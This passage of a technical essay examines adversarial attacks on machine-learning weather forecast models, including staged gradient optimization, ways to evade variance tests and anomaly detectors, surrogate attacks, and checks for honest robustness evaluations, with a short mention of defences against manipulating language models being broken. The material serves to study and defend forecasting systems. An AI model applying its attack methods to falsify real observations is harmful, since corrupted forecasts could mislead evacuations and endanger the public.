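The comparison is not entirely fair to the earlier attacks, which were designed for other tasks. But a forecasting centre testing its model would probably start with existing attacks, so it could easily make the same mistake. The full attack still replaces 40 stages with two, so it may also miss worse perturbations, and its results are a lower limit on GenCast's sensitivity.

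### When chaos makes an exact gradient useless

A more accurate gradient usually leads to a better attack on an image classifier, but in a chaotic system even an exact gradient can be useless for finding an attack.

The reason is that the same product of Jacobians determines both the gradient of the loss and the largest Lyapunov exponent, as *Position* (2026), a paper on forecasting time series, points out. This exponent is the average exponential rate at which infinitesimal errors grow, so a system whose errors grow exponentially also has gradients that grow exponentially. *On the difficulty of learning chaotic dynamics with RNNs* (2021) proves that the gradients of a recurrent network, which feeds its state back into itself, must diverge if the network settles into chaotic behaviour. The central part of the proof holds for any model that computes each state from the one before, as a weather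 model does in a rollout.

Suppose small errors double every two days, growing 32-fold in 10 days and about 33,000-fold in 30. Suppose also that two unrelated weather maps for the same season typically differ by 10 °C at a given place. According to the gradient, a starting change of 0.1 °C could alter the temperature there by a plausible 3.2 °C after 10 days, but by about 3,300 °C after 30 days, which is impossible. At 30 days the gradient is valid only for starting changes well below 0.0003 °C. Beyond that range, the forecast temperature rises and falls irregularly as the starting change increases, and the gradient can't be used to find the change with the greatest effect.

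Several of the warning signs stop being informative at such long lead times. Almost any small change, random or deliberately chosen, eventually leads to different weather, and a larger change can't make the forecasts differ more than two unrelated weather maps do. Random search may then do as well as a gradient attack, a one-step attack may do as well as a fifty-step one, and allowing larger changes may not make the attack any stronger. These results would suggest gradient masking in a classifier, but even a perfect weather model would produce them.

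Nor does a very large gradient show that an attacker could produce a chosen outcome.

Cutting the gradient calculation short doesn't solve the problem. *Differentiability in Unrolled Training of Neural Physics Simulators on Transient Dynamics* (2024) examines networks trained over many simulated steps. If the system is chaotic, full gradients explode over long periods. Cutting the links between steps avoids the explosion, but the error in the gradient grows with the square of the number of steps. For an attack on the starting state, cutting every link would be worse, because no gradient would reach the input.

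*Gradients are Not All You Need* (2021) recommends using gradients when the Jacobian of each step has eigenvalues small enough that repeated steps don't amplify changes. Otherwise, it suggests methods that need only the model's output, preferably applied to a smoothed version of the loss. Averaging the loss over many slightly different inputs smooths out its smallest fluctuations, and the slope of this average can reveal a broader trend.

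### Optimizing a long forecast in stages

Vonich and Hakim managed to optimize GraphCast over periods at which gradients might be expected to fail. When they had previously tried to fit a whole forecast at once, the optimizer ran into trouble beyond about five days. In their study of forecasts for 2020, they therefore lengthened the forecast in stages:

1. Run a two-day forecast and compare it with ERA5 at every six-hour step.
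2. Calculate the gradient of the total error and adjust the starting state. Repeat this many times.
3. Extend the forecast by three days, starting from the adjusted state, and optimize again.
4. Continue until the forecast reaches its full length.

Each stage reduces the errors that the next one has to handle. If errors double every two days, cutting the growing part of the initial error eightfold keeps the forecast close to the real weather for six more days. The remaining error is then small enough that the linear approximation still works for the next stage's gradient. Vonich and Hakim note that researchers in data assimilation used a similar approach in the 1990s.

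The later stages also need smaller adjustments, because the same change to the starting state has more time to grow. In their later study, Vonich and Hakim used periods of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 days and reduced the initial step size in proportion to the length of the period.

An attacker could use the same method. A direct search for a perturbation that changes the weather ten days ahead might stall, while a search that first controls the second day and then works forward might succeed. A failed ten-day attack is therefore weak evidence of robustness unless the researchers have also tried attacking in stages.

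The success at long range suggests that GraphCast amplifies small errors more slowly than the atmosphere does, at least in the directions that most affect the optimization. In the 2020 forecasts, the remaining error grew quickly on the first day but then took 5.8 days to double. At that rate, errors grow only about 3-fold in 10 days and 36-fold in 30, compared with 32-fold and 33,000-fold in the earlier example. They grow even more slowly if the 5.8-day doubling time refers to squared error, which is what Vonich and Hakim plotted. Gradients would remain useful for much longer in a model with such slow error growth.

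This growth rate is an average over the errors that remained after the optimizer had removed many of the fastest-growing ones, so it doesn't measure GraphCast's greatest sensitivity. GraphCast also reacted strongly to random noise in Lehmann and colleagues' tests, which shows that it doesn't respond smoothly to every change.

Successful optimization also doesn't show that the model behaves realistically. Vonich and Hakim left GraphCast's starting state unchanged and fitted a correction to its weights separately for each forecast. The correction had only 1,536 adjustable numbers, yet it reduced the error at ten days by 71%. In a final experiment, they fitted a separate correction for each day of the forecast. The average error over ten days fell by 87%, compared with 79% when they adjusted only the starting state. This made them less sure that their earlier 30-day forecasts had revealed a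 longer limit to predictability, because they could not tell where realistic correction ends and overfitting to one sequence of weather begins.

Differences in error growth could also distort comparisons between models. Suppose one model has realistic, rapid error growth and another is too smooth. At a lead time of two weeks, a gradient attack might steer the smooth model but fail on the realistic one. The realistic model would then look more robust because the attack is harder to optimize against it, even if a better search method could steer both.

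### Checks for a robustness evaluation

Before reporting that a forecast model withstands attacks, researchers should check that its gradient predicts what the model actually does. For a direction d and a small step h, they can compare

[ℓ(x + hd) − ℓ(x − hd)] / (2h)

with g·d, where ℓ is the forecast quantity under attack and g is its gradient. This is a finite-difference test. The two values should agree over a range of h. If h is too large, the response is no longer linear, and if it is too small, rounding errors dominate. The largest h at which they agree shows how big a perturbation the gradient can guide. If they never agree, the gradient is unreliable at that lead time.

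The test should include the direction the attack chose, since a gradient may be accurate in random directions but not in that one. With an ensemble model such as GenCast, both forecasts must use the same random noise, or ordinary differences between ensemble members will hide the response. If both forecasts run all 40 denoising stages but g comes from the two-stage approximation, the test would show how much of GenCast's sensitivity the approximation misses.

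Numerical precision needs its own control. The researchers can run the unperturbed forecast on two kinds of hardware to measure the effect of rounding, then repeat some attacks with 64-bit numbers. They can't infer anything about robustness from a response smaller than the rounding differences. If the attack becomes stronger at higher precision, the original result was partly a numerical artefact.

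Both the search for a perturbation and its final test need several random seeds, because an optimizer can fit the perturbation too closely to the particular noise it has seen. Athalye and colleagues found this with a defence that randomly resized and padded images. An attack that used a small, fixed set of these changes left 32.8% accuracy, while one that sampled the full range reduced it to zero. Researchers should therefore test a finished perturbation on fresh noise. Athalye and colleagues also recommend running several attacks and counting the most damaging one for each input, because averaging over whole attacks can hide individual failures.

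A test should increase the permitted perturbation from tiny to unrealistically large. The effect on the forecast should first rise roughly in proportion to the perturbation, then level off near the difference between two unrelated weather maps. Levelling off much earlier suggests the search has stalled or the model removes the perturbation.

When an attack is allowed to make unrealistically large changes, researchers can make sure that a successful input exists by replacing the whole analysis with one from which the model correctly forecast extreme weather in the target city on a past date. If an attack with no size limit can't match that forecast, the attack is too weak. This is a better test than expecting success at every target, because some weather maps may be impossible for both the model and the atmosphere to produce.

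A gradient-free search can check the result of a gradient attack, but it needs a limited set of patterns. In a linear model with five million inputs, 1,000 random directions together capture only about 1.4% of the effect of the best perturbation, so a failed search over them is almost no evidence of robustness. A few hundred forecasts can search combinations of 50 differences between a centre's perturbed analyses much more thoroughly. If this search finds a more damaging combination than a gradient attack restricted to the same patterns, the gradient attack has underestimated the model's vulnerability.

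While the response remains linear, any attack on a wide region should change the forecast at least as much as the leading singular vector does at the same size. If that vector grows tenfold, a perturbation of length 0.1 can change the forecast by 1, so an attack that achieves only 0.6 under the same limit and measure of size has failed to find the worst case. Winkler and Denhard's gradient-free method can supply this minimum even for Pangu-Weather's official code. Its result is a lower bound on the largest possible change, so an attack that beats it could still fall far short.

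## What the record of failed defences implies for forecasting

Vision researchers adopted checks like these after many published defences had failed. Most had withstood the attacks in their own papers, but other researchers broke them with adaptive attacks, which exploit full knowledge of the defence. Some of the same ideas are now being considered for weather models, where almost nobody has tried to break them.

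### The record in vision

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, examined ten methods for telling adversarial images from ordinary ones. They defeated all ten, mainly by including the detector in the attack's optimization. Such an attack minimizes a sum like

ℓ(x + δ) + λ · d(x + δ)

where ℓ is small when the classifier gives the attacker's answer, d is the detector's suspicion score and λ sets the balance between them. One detector looked for patterns that are rare in ordinary images of handwritten digits. Carlini and Wagner traced its success to pixels at the edge of the picture, which are nearly always black in that dataset and which earlier attacks had altered. The telltale sign was a quirk of the data, not a property of adversarial examples.

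In 2018, Athalye and colleagues studied nine defences accepted at ICLR, a leading conference. The developers of these defences claimed they were secure against an attacker with full access to the network. Seven relied on masked gradients. Their new attacks broke six of those seven completely and the other partly.

By 2020 most developers knew to test their defences against adaptive attacks. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) still circumvented thirteen recent defences whose developers had tried to do this. One defence protected speech recognition by transcribing the first part of a recording separately and comparing the result with the start of the full transcript. Earlier adversarial recordings produced mismatched transcripts, so the new attack optimized for both transcripts at once. No single strategy worked against all thirteen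 defences.

The common cause was weak evaluation by the defences' developers. They used standard attacks, or adaptive ones that didn't target the part of the defence that mattered, and took the failure of those attacks as evidence of robustness.

Adversarial training has held up much better. Athalye and colleagues could not push the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' classifier below what its developers had claimed. But progress has been slow. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues reached 74% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 and predicted a ceiling near 90%. They estimated a similar ceiling for people, because some attacks change the image so much that the original label no longer fits.

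Randomized smoothing has survived because it comes with a proof. It classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes the most common answer. If the majority is large enough, a small perturbation can't change that answer. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) certified correct answers for 49% of ImageNet test images against perturbations with a total length of up to 0.5, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1.

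Purification by diffusion models looked promising for several years. The defence adds noise to an image and lets a diffusion model remove it, in the hope that the adversarial perturbation disappears too. In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2025) found that earlier tests had used inaccurate gradients and judged each image on a single random purification. When they fixed those problems, the protection collapsed. A majority vote over several purified copies restored some of it, but a different kind of attack removed it again.

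The pattern has reappeared outside vision. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked twelve defences meant to stop people from manipulating language models. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the developers had reported attack success rates near zero.

### Smoothing and purifying an analysis

Smoothing can be adapted to forecasts by taking the median of many forecasts from noisy analyses. Chiang, Curry and colleagues (2020) proved a guarantee for continuous outputs in *Detection as Regression*. If the length of the attacker's perturbation equals the standard deviation of the noise in any one direction, the median stays between the 16th and 84th percentiles of the noisy forecasts made without the attack. If the perturbation is twice as long, the range widens to the 2nd and 98th percentiles.

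The guarantee is of almost no use for a global analysis. In the earlier illustration, background errors consist of 10,000 independent patterns and an attack changes each by 7% of its typical error, so the attack's total length is 0.07 × √10,000, or 7 typical errors. To guarantee that the median stays between the 16th and 84th percentiles, the centre would have to add noise seven times as large as the background error, which would make the forecasts useless. An ordinary ensemble uses perturbations closer in size to the background error, so its median has no meaningful protection of this kind.

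The same arithmetic applies to purification, which adds noise to the input and then removes it with a diffusion model. Noise as large as the background error easily hides a change of 7% in any one pattern, but the attacker coordinates the changes so that they add up to seven times the noise in the direction that matters to the forecast. The diffusion model would have to detect that the combined pattern is unnatural, and an attacker can optimize against that detection too. GenCast is a diffusion model, and its repeated noise removal did not stop the attack on it. Purification seems to be untested as a defence for global analyses.

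### Why a variance test catches so few attacks

Forecasting centres already screen their observations. According to Imgrund and colleagues, they usually check whether a measurement is consistent with others nearby and at earlier times, and whether it is reasonably close to the best estimate. These checks are meant to catch faulty instruments, so the researchers asked whether a statistical test could better detect a deliberate attack.

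An attack adds its own variance to that of the background error, so the researchers used a chi-square test to check whether the total was higher than it should be. They assumed that the normal variance never changes and that the defender knows it exactly, two advantages that no real centre has. Even so, the test caught only about 3% of their attacks for wind and temperature and 0.20% for rain.

The rise in variance is too small for the test to detect. An attack that produces a false wind extreme increases the standard deviation by about 0.08% on average, and therefore the variance by about 0.16%. A variance estimated from N independent values has a typical relative error of √(2/N). For one variable at the study's 65,160 grid points, that error is 0.55%, more than three times the rise caused by the attack.

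Pooling all five million values would reduce the error in the estimated variance to about 0.06%. If the values were independent, a test with a 5% false-alarm rate on clean analyses would catch roughly four in five attacks. But neighbouring values have similar errors, so together they contain much less information than five million independent values would. The normal variance also changes from day to day, and a natural change of 1% would hide the 0.16% rise caused by an attack.

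The reported rates also depend on how strict the test is. A test for increased variance flags an attacked analysis at least as often as a clean one, so the 0.20% for rain implies that it would flag at most one clean analysis in 500, or about one every four months at four analyses a day. A centre that could tolerate more false alarms could use a less strict test and catch more attacks.

### What better detectors could use

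The variance test does not measure how errors are arranged on the map. Suppose the grid consists of pairs of neighbouring points whose errors have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. An attack adds 0.04 at one point of each pair and subtracts 0.04 at the other. The average variance rises by 0.16%, as before, but the variance of the difference between the paired errors, normally 0.2, rises by 3.2%. With 32,580 independent pairs, the typical error in measuring the variance of the differences is about 0.8%. A test of that variance with a false-alarm rate of 1% would detect this attack more than nine times in ten.

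An attacker who knew about the test would change both points in the same direction. The variance of their sum would then rise by less than 0.2%, and the attack would again be indistinguishable from random error. But the attacker could no longer use any pattern with sharp local contrasts. A good detector can therefore reduce the damage from attacks even if it never detects one, and the variance test's low detection rates provide little evidence of how large that reduction could be.

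An attack can be hard to detect with one test and easy to detect with another. Deng and colleagues measured how much each attack disturbed the similarity between successive temperature maps. On their global data, the score was 0.029 for their own attack, FABLE, between 0.06 and 0.08 for three other multi-step attacks, and 0.225 for random noise. FABLE's score is low partly because it favours fine patterns, but those are the patterns that would stand out if a forecasting centre compared the analysis with the short forecast used to make it.

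Attackers have already removed several visible signs of tampering, much as Carlini and Wagner's attacks removed statistical ones. When Arif and colleagues confined their changes to South America, the altered area stood out as a distinct patch until they penalized abrupt jumps. In their study of cyclone tracks, Deng and colleagues found that a simpler version of their attack produced zigzag paths that a forecaster would notice. After they restricted changes far from the original and intended paths, the false-alarm rate, which measures stray tracks, fell from 53% to 5%, and the share of intended tracks that appeared rose from 7% to 56%.

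A detector could instead learn what normal weather looks like. The same study assumes a defender who trains such an anomaly detector on clean historical observations. But extreme weather is anomalous by definition, as Imgrund and colleagues point out, so a detector strict enough to reject a false hurricane might also reject the observations of a real one.

### Adversarial training for forecasts

Imgrund and colleagues expect adversarial training of a leading weather model to require too much computation to be practical or to make its forecasts worse, and they leave the question to meteorologists. They recommend at least testing new models against attacks. Greater robustness would force an attacker to make larger changes to the input, which a statistical test could detect more easily. Adversarial training and detection might therefore work better together than either does alone.

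Published trials seem to be limited to smaller models. In *Targeted adversarial attacks on wind power forecasts*, Heinrich, Scholz and colleagues (2024) attacked a network that predicts wind power across Germany from weather maps. They scored its robustness from 0 (very vulnerable) to 1 (very robust). It scored below 0.10 after ordinary training, and above 0.46 for every attack they tried after adversarial training. A second network, which predicted the output of single wind farms, scored above 0.78 without adversarial training.

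This is encouraging, but predicting power from wind is much easier than predicting the wind, because power output depends directly on the wind and errors don't grow over a long rollout. The score also measures error against a fixed target, so a network can score better by responding too little to the wind.

Mahendran and colleagues recognize this problem in their white paper for ECMWF. They think developers should train on adversarial perturbations only where a small change to the input greatly changes the model's output when it should not. That amounts to training on true-response error, and finding suitable cases requires a physics-based model or some other reference.

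### Comparing forecasts with a physics-based model

A centre could also check the learned model's forecasts against those of a physics-based model. Imgrund and colleagues consider doing this whenever the learned model predicts extreme weather, and conclude that it is not enough. An attack that removes a hurricane from the forecast would not trigger the check. If the two models disagree, the learned one may be right, since GenCast has predicted extreme events earlier and more accurately than physics-based systems.

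The first objection applies only if the check is triggered by an extreme forecast. ECMWF and NOAA already run physics-based models every day, so they could compare every learned forecast with a physics-based one, including the calm forecasts. A hidden hurricane would then show up as a storm in one forecast and fair weather in the other.

The second objection, that most alarms would be false, is harder to avoid. Suppose the models disagree seriously about a city in 1% of ordinary forecasts, one forecast in 10,000 is under attack, and 90% of attacks cause such a disagreement. Fewer than one disagreement in 100 would then come from an attack. But even an alarm that doesn't prove an attack can help forecasters decide what to check first, such as which observations shifted the forecast.

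A more basic limitation is that both models usually start from the same analysis, so comparing their forecasts would not expose falsified data that exploit a real sensitivity of the atmosphere. Starting the second model from another centre's analysis would help, though centres use data from many of the same satellites.

Mahendran and colleagues suggest combining several models for a similar reason. Even if a perturbation small enough to pass as noise can fool one model, there may be none that fools all of them. One of the thirteen image-classifier defences broken in 2020 combined several networks trained to make different mistakes, which gives some reason to doubt this. Learned weather models also share training data, so they may share weaknesses. Adding a physics-based model gives more real diversity than adding another learned one.

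The white paper goes further and calls attacks on physics-based models unfeasible because of the cost and time involved, which is too strong. Hoffman's group steered simulated hurricanes in such a model more than twenty years ago, and forecasting centres have long computed the patterns to which their own models are most sensitive. Attacking a physics-based model does, however, need far more computing and expertise than attacking a network that anybody can download.

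### What the white paper recommends

The white paper appeared in February 2026. Its authors work for the technology company Eviden and wrote it under an EU programme that ECMWF helps to run, but the views are their own. Mahendran and colleagues make four recommendations:

- Weather services should develop voluntary codes of conduct that cover cybersecurity and human oversight.
- They should adopt and evaluate methods that explain a model's predictions.
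- They should keep monitoring and improving their measures against adversarial attacks.
- They should communicate openly about their explanation methods and security practices.

The codes would be voluntary because the EU AI Act does not specifically regulate weather forecasting. The white paper also proposes testing for shifts in the distribution of the input data, checking each station against its neighbours, and checking the global state against earlier ones. It recommends red-teaming, in which a separate team tries to break into the system before a real attacker does, but it reports no experiments on any of these proposals.

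According to the white paper, attackers may sometimes evade monitoring, and the benefits of adversarial training may not justify the loss of accuracy. The paper therefore gives priority to securing the data through access controls, encrypted satellite transmissions and separate network zones. This is sensible because these measures don't require anyone to know what a harmful perturbation looks like. They offer less protection against a satellite's own operator. Imgrund and colleagues include a malicious operator in their threat model, and advise military and space users to rely only on trusted sources, even if this makes their forecasts less accurate.

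How much forecasters should disclose about their systems is a harder question. Mahendran and colleagues note that the attack on GenCast required knowledge of how assimilation, error checks and the model work, which weather services routinely publish. They add that explanation methods can reveal weaknesses to an attacker, who can also manipulate the explanations. They still treat transparency as a guiding principle for the field, partly because an attacker would usually also need to breach a secure system.

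### Where the comparison with vision holds

The failed defences in vision were fixed functions. An attacker could download the classifier and its detector and run both repeatedly until a perturbation passed. An attacker could do the same with a variance test, a purifier or an anomaly detector that a forecasting centre placed in front of a published weather model. The record is a good guide for these defences, and a claim that one is robust deserves little trust until somebody has seriously tried to break it.

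A forecasting centre also has resources that an image classifier lacks. Its observations come from many independent instruments, and an attacker who controls one satellite doesn't control the others. In the illustration with 10,000 patterns, the attack moves the forecast for its target about seven times as far as a typical background error does. A centre could therefore look for a sudden jump between successive forecasts for the same city and day. It could then repeat the assimilation, leaving out each major data source in turn. If a false heat wave disappeared when one satellite was left out, forecasters would know to check that satellite's data.

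Genuine observations can also cause such jumps, especially over oceans, where data are sparse. Repeating the assimilation also takes a lot of computing, even though a learned forecast takes little. The white paper proposes, as one use of explanation methods, measuring how much each observing system contributes to a forecast. A centre could use the same measurement to spot a source with suspiciously large influence.

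Repeated analyses help the defender too. New, genuine observations correct part of an earlier falsification, so an attacker who wants the false forecast to last has to keep attacking. In the variance example, the effect of a single attack was about 0.3 times the random error of the test. If the attacker falsified four analyses a day for a month, the combined effect would be about three times the random error, provided that the normal variance was known and the errors were independent between analyses.

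Imgrund and colleagues suggest that the same process could also help an attacker. Each analysis carries forward information from earlier observations, so an attacker could spread smaller changes over a longer period and reduce the jumps between forecasts. Whether the process helps the attacker or the defender more depends on how quickly unaltered observations remove the earlier changes, and nobody has measured that for such an attack.

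Verification, which compares forecasts with the observed weather, eventually exposes a false forecast. This comes too late for a city that did not evacuate, but it gives investigators a date and a set of observations to examine. Verification is therefore a better defence against a long campaign of attacks than against an attacker who needs to succeed only once.

### How much the attacker can rehearse

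An attacker gets few attempts on the live system, so a search that relied only on watching the centre's forecasts could take more than a year. A universal perturbation, which works at many different times, might shorten the search by letting the attacker reuse what earlier attempts had revealed. Imgrund and colleagues mention this possibility but did not try to find such a perturbation.

Open weights remove much of this protection. Anyone can rehearse an attack on archived analyses thousands of times without touching the real system. If a centre keeps its weights secret, the attacker would need to train a surrogate on published forecasts. Imgrund and colleagues expect this to be slow, because the attacker can't choose the inputs.

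In the cyclone study, Deng and colleagues attacked TempestExtremes, tracking software that applies fixed rules and provides no gradients. An attack that relied on querying the software produced none of the intended tracks for ten major storms. An attack through a surrogate, a neural network trained to imitate the software, produced 75% of the intended tracks, even though the network missed about 19% of the cyclone positions that the software found. But the researchers could run the software as often as they liked to create training data. An outsider trying to copy a secret weather model would have a much harder task.

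Attackers can rehearse least reliably against data assimilation, because they don't know exactly which other observations will arrive. That obstacle may shrink as researchers develop networks that forecast directly from observations. Imgrund and colleagues point out that an attacker could then compute the gradient for each individual measurement. A centre that adopted such a system would lose the separate assimilation stage, which now filters the attacker's changes.

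### What a convincing test would include

Very few defences for forecasting have been tested against an attack designed to beat them. The variance test comes closest among the detectors, because the attack on GenCast limits the same quantity that the test measures. The wind-power study attacked its network again after adversarial training. Purification, physical consistency checks and comparisons between models are still only proposals for global forecasts.

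A convincing test would measure the damage an attacker can do without being caught. If y stands for the observations, A for data assimilation, F for the forecast model and D for the defence's suspicion score, the attacker's task is to

maximize ‖F(A(y + δ)) − F(A(y))‖ while keeping D(y + δ) ≤ τ

where δ changes only the observations the attacker controls and τ is the level that triggers an alarm. The researchers would solve this once without the defence and once with it. If the largest undetected change in a city's temperature fell from 25 °C to 3 °C, the defence would be valuable even if it never identified an attacker. If it fell only to 22 °C, a high detection rate against older attacks would mean little.

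Researchers should set a defence's alarm threshold using several years of attack-free operational data, including hurricanes, heat waves and instrument failures, and report how many false alarms forecasters would have to investigate. They should also let the attacker spread the changes over several days, and test a case in which the attacker operates one of the satellites. When the defence compares the learned model with a physics-based one, the attack should try to shift both models' forecasts.

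The attacker should know everything about the defence except information that the centre can keep secret, such as observations that have not yet arrived. A second test could hide the weights and make the attacker build a surrogate model, which would show how much protection secrecy adds. People who did not design the defence should carry out the attacks, with enough time and computing power to change their approach if the first one fails.
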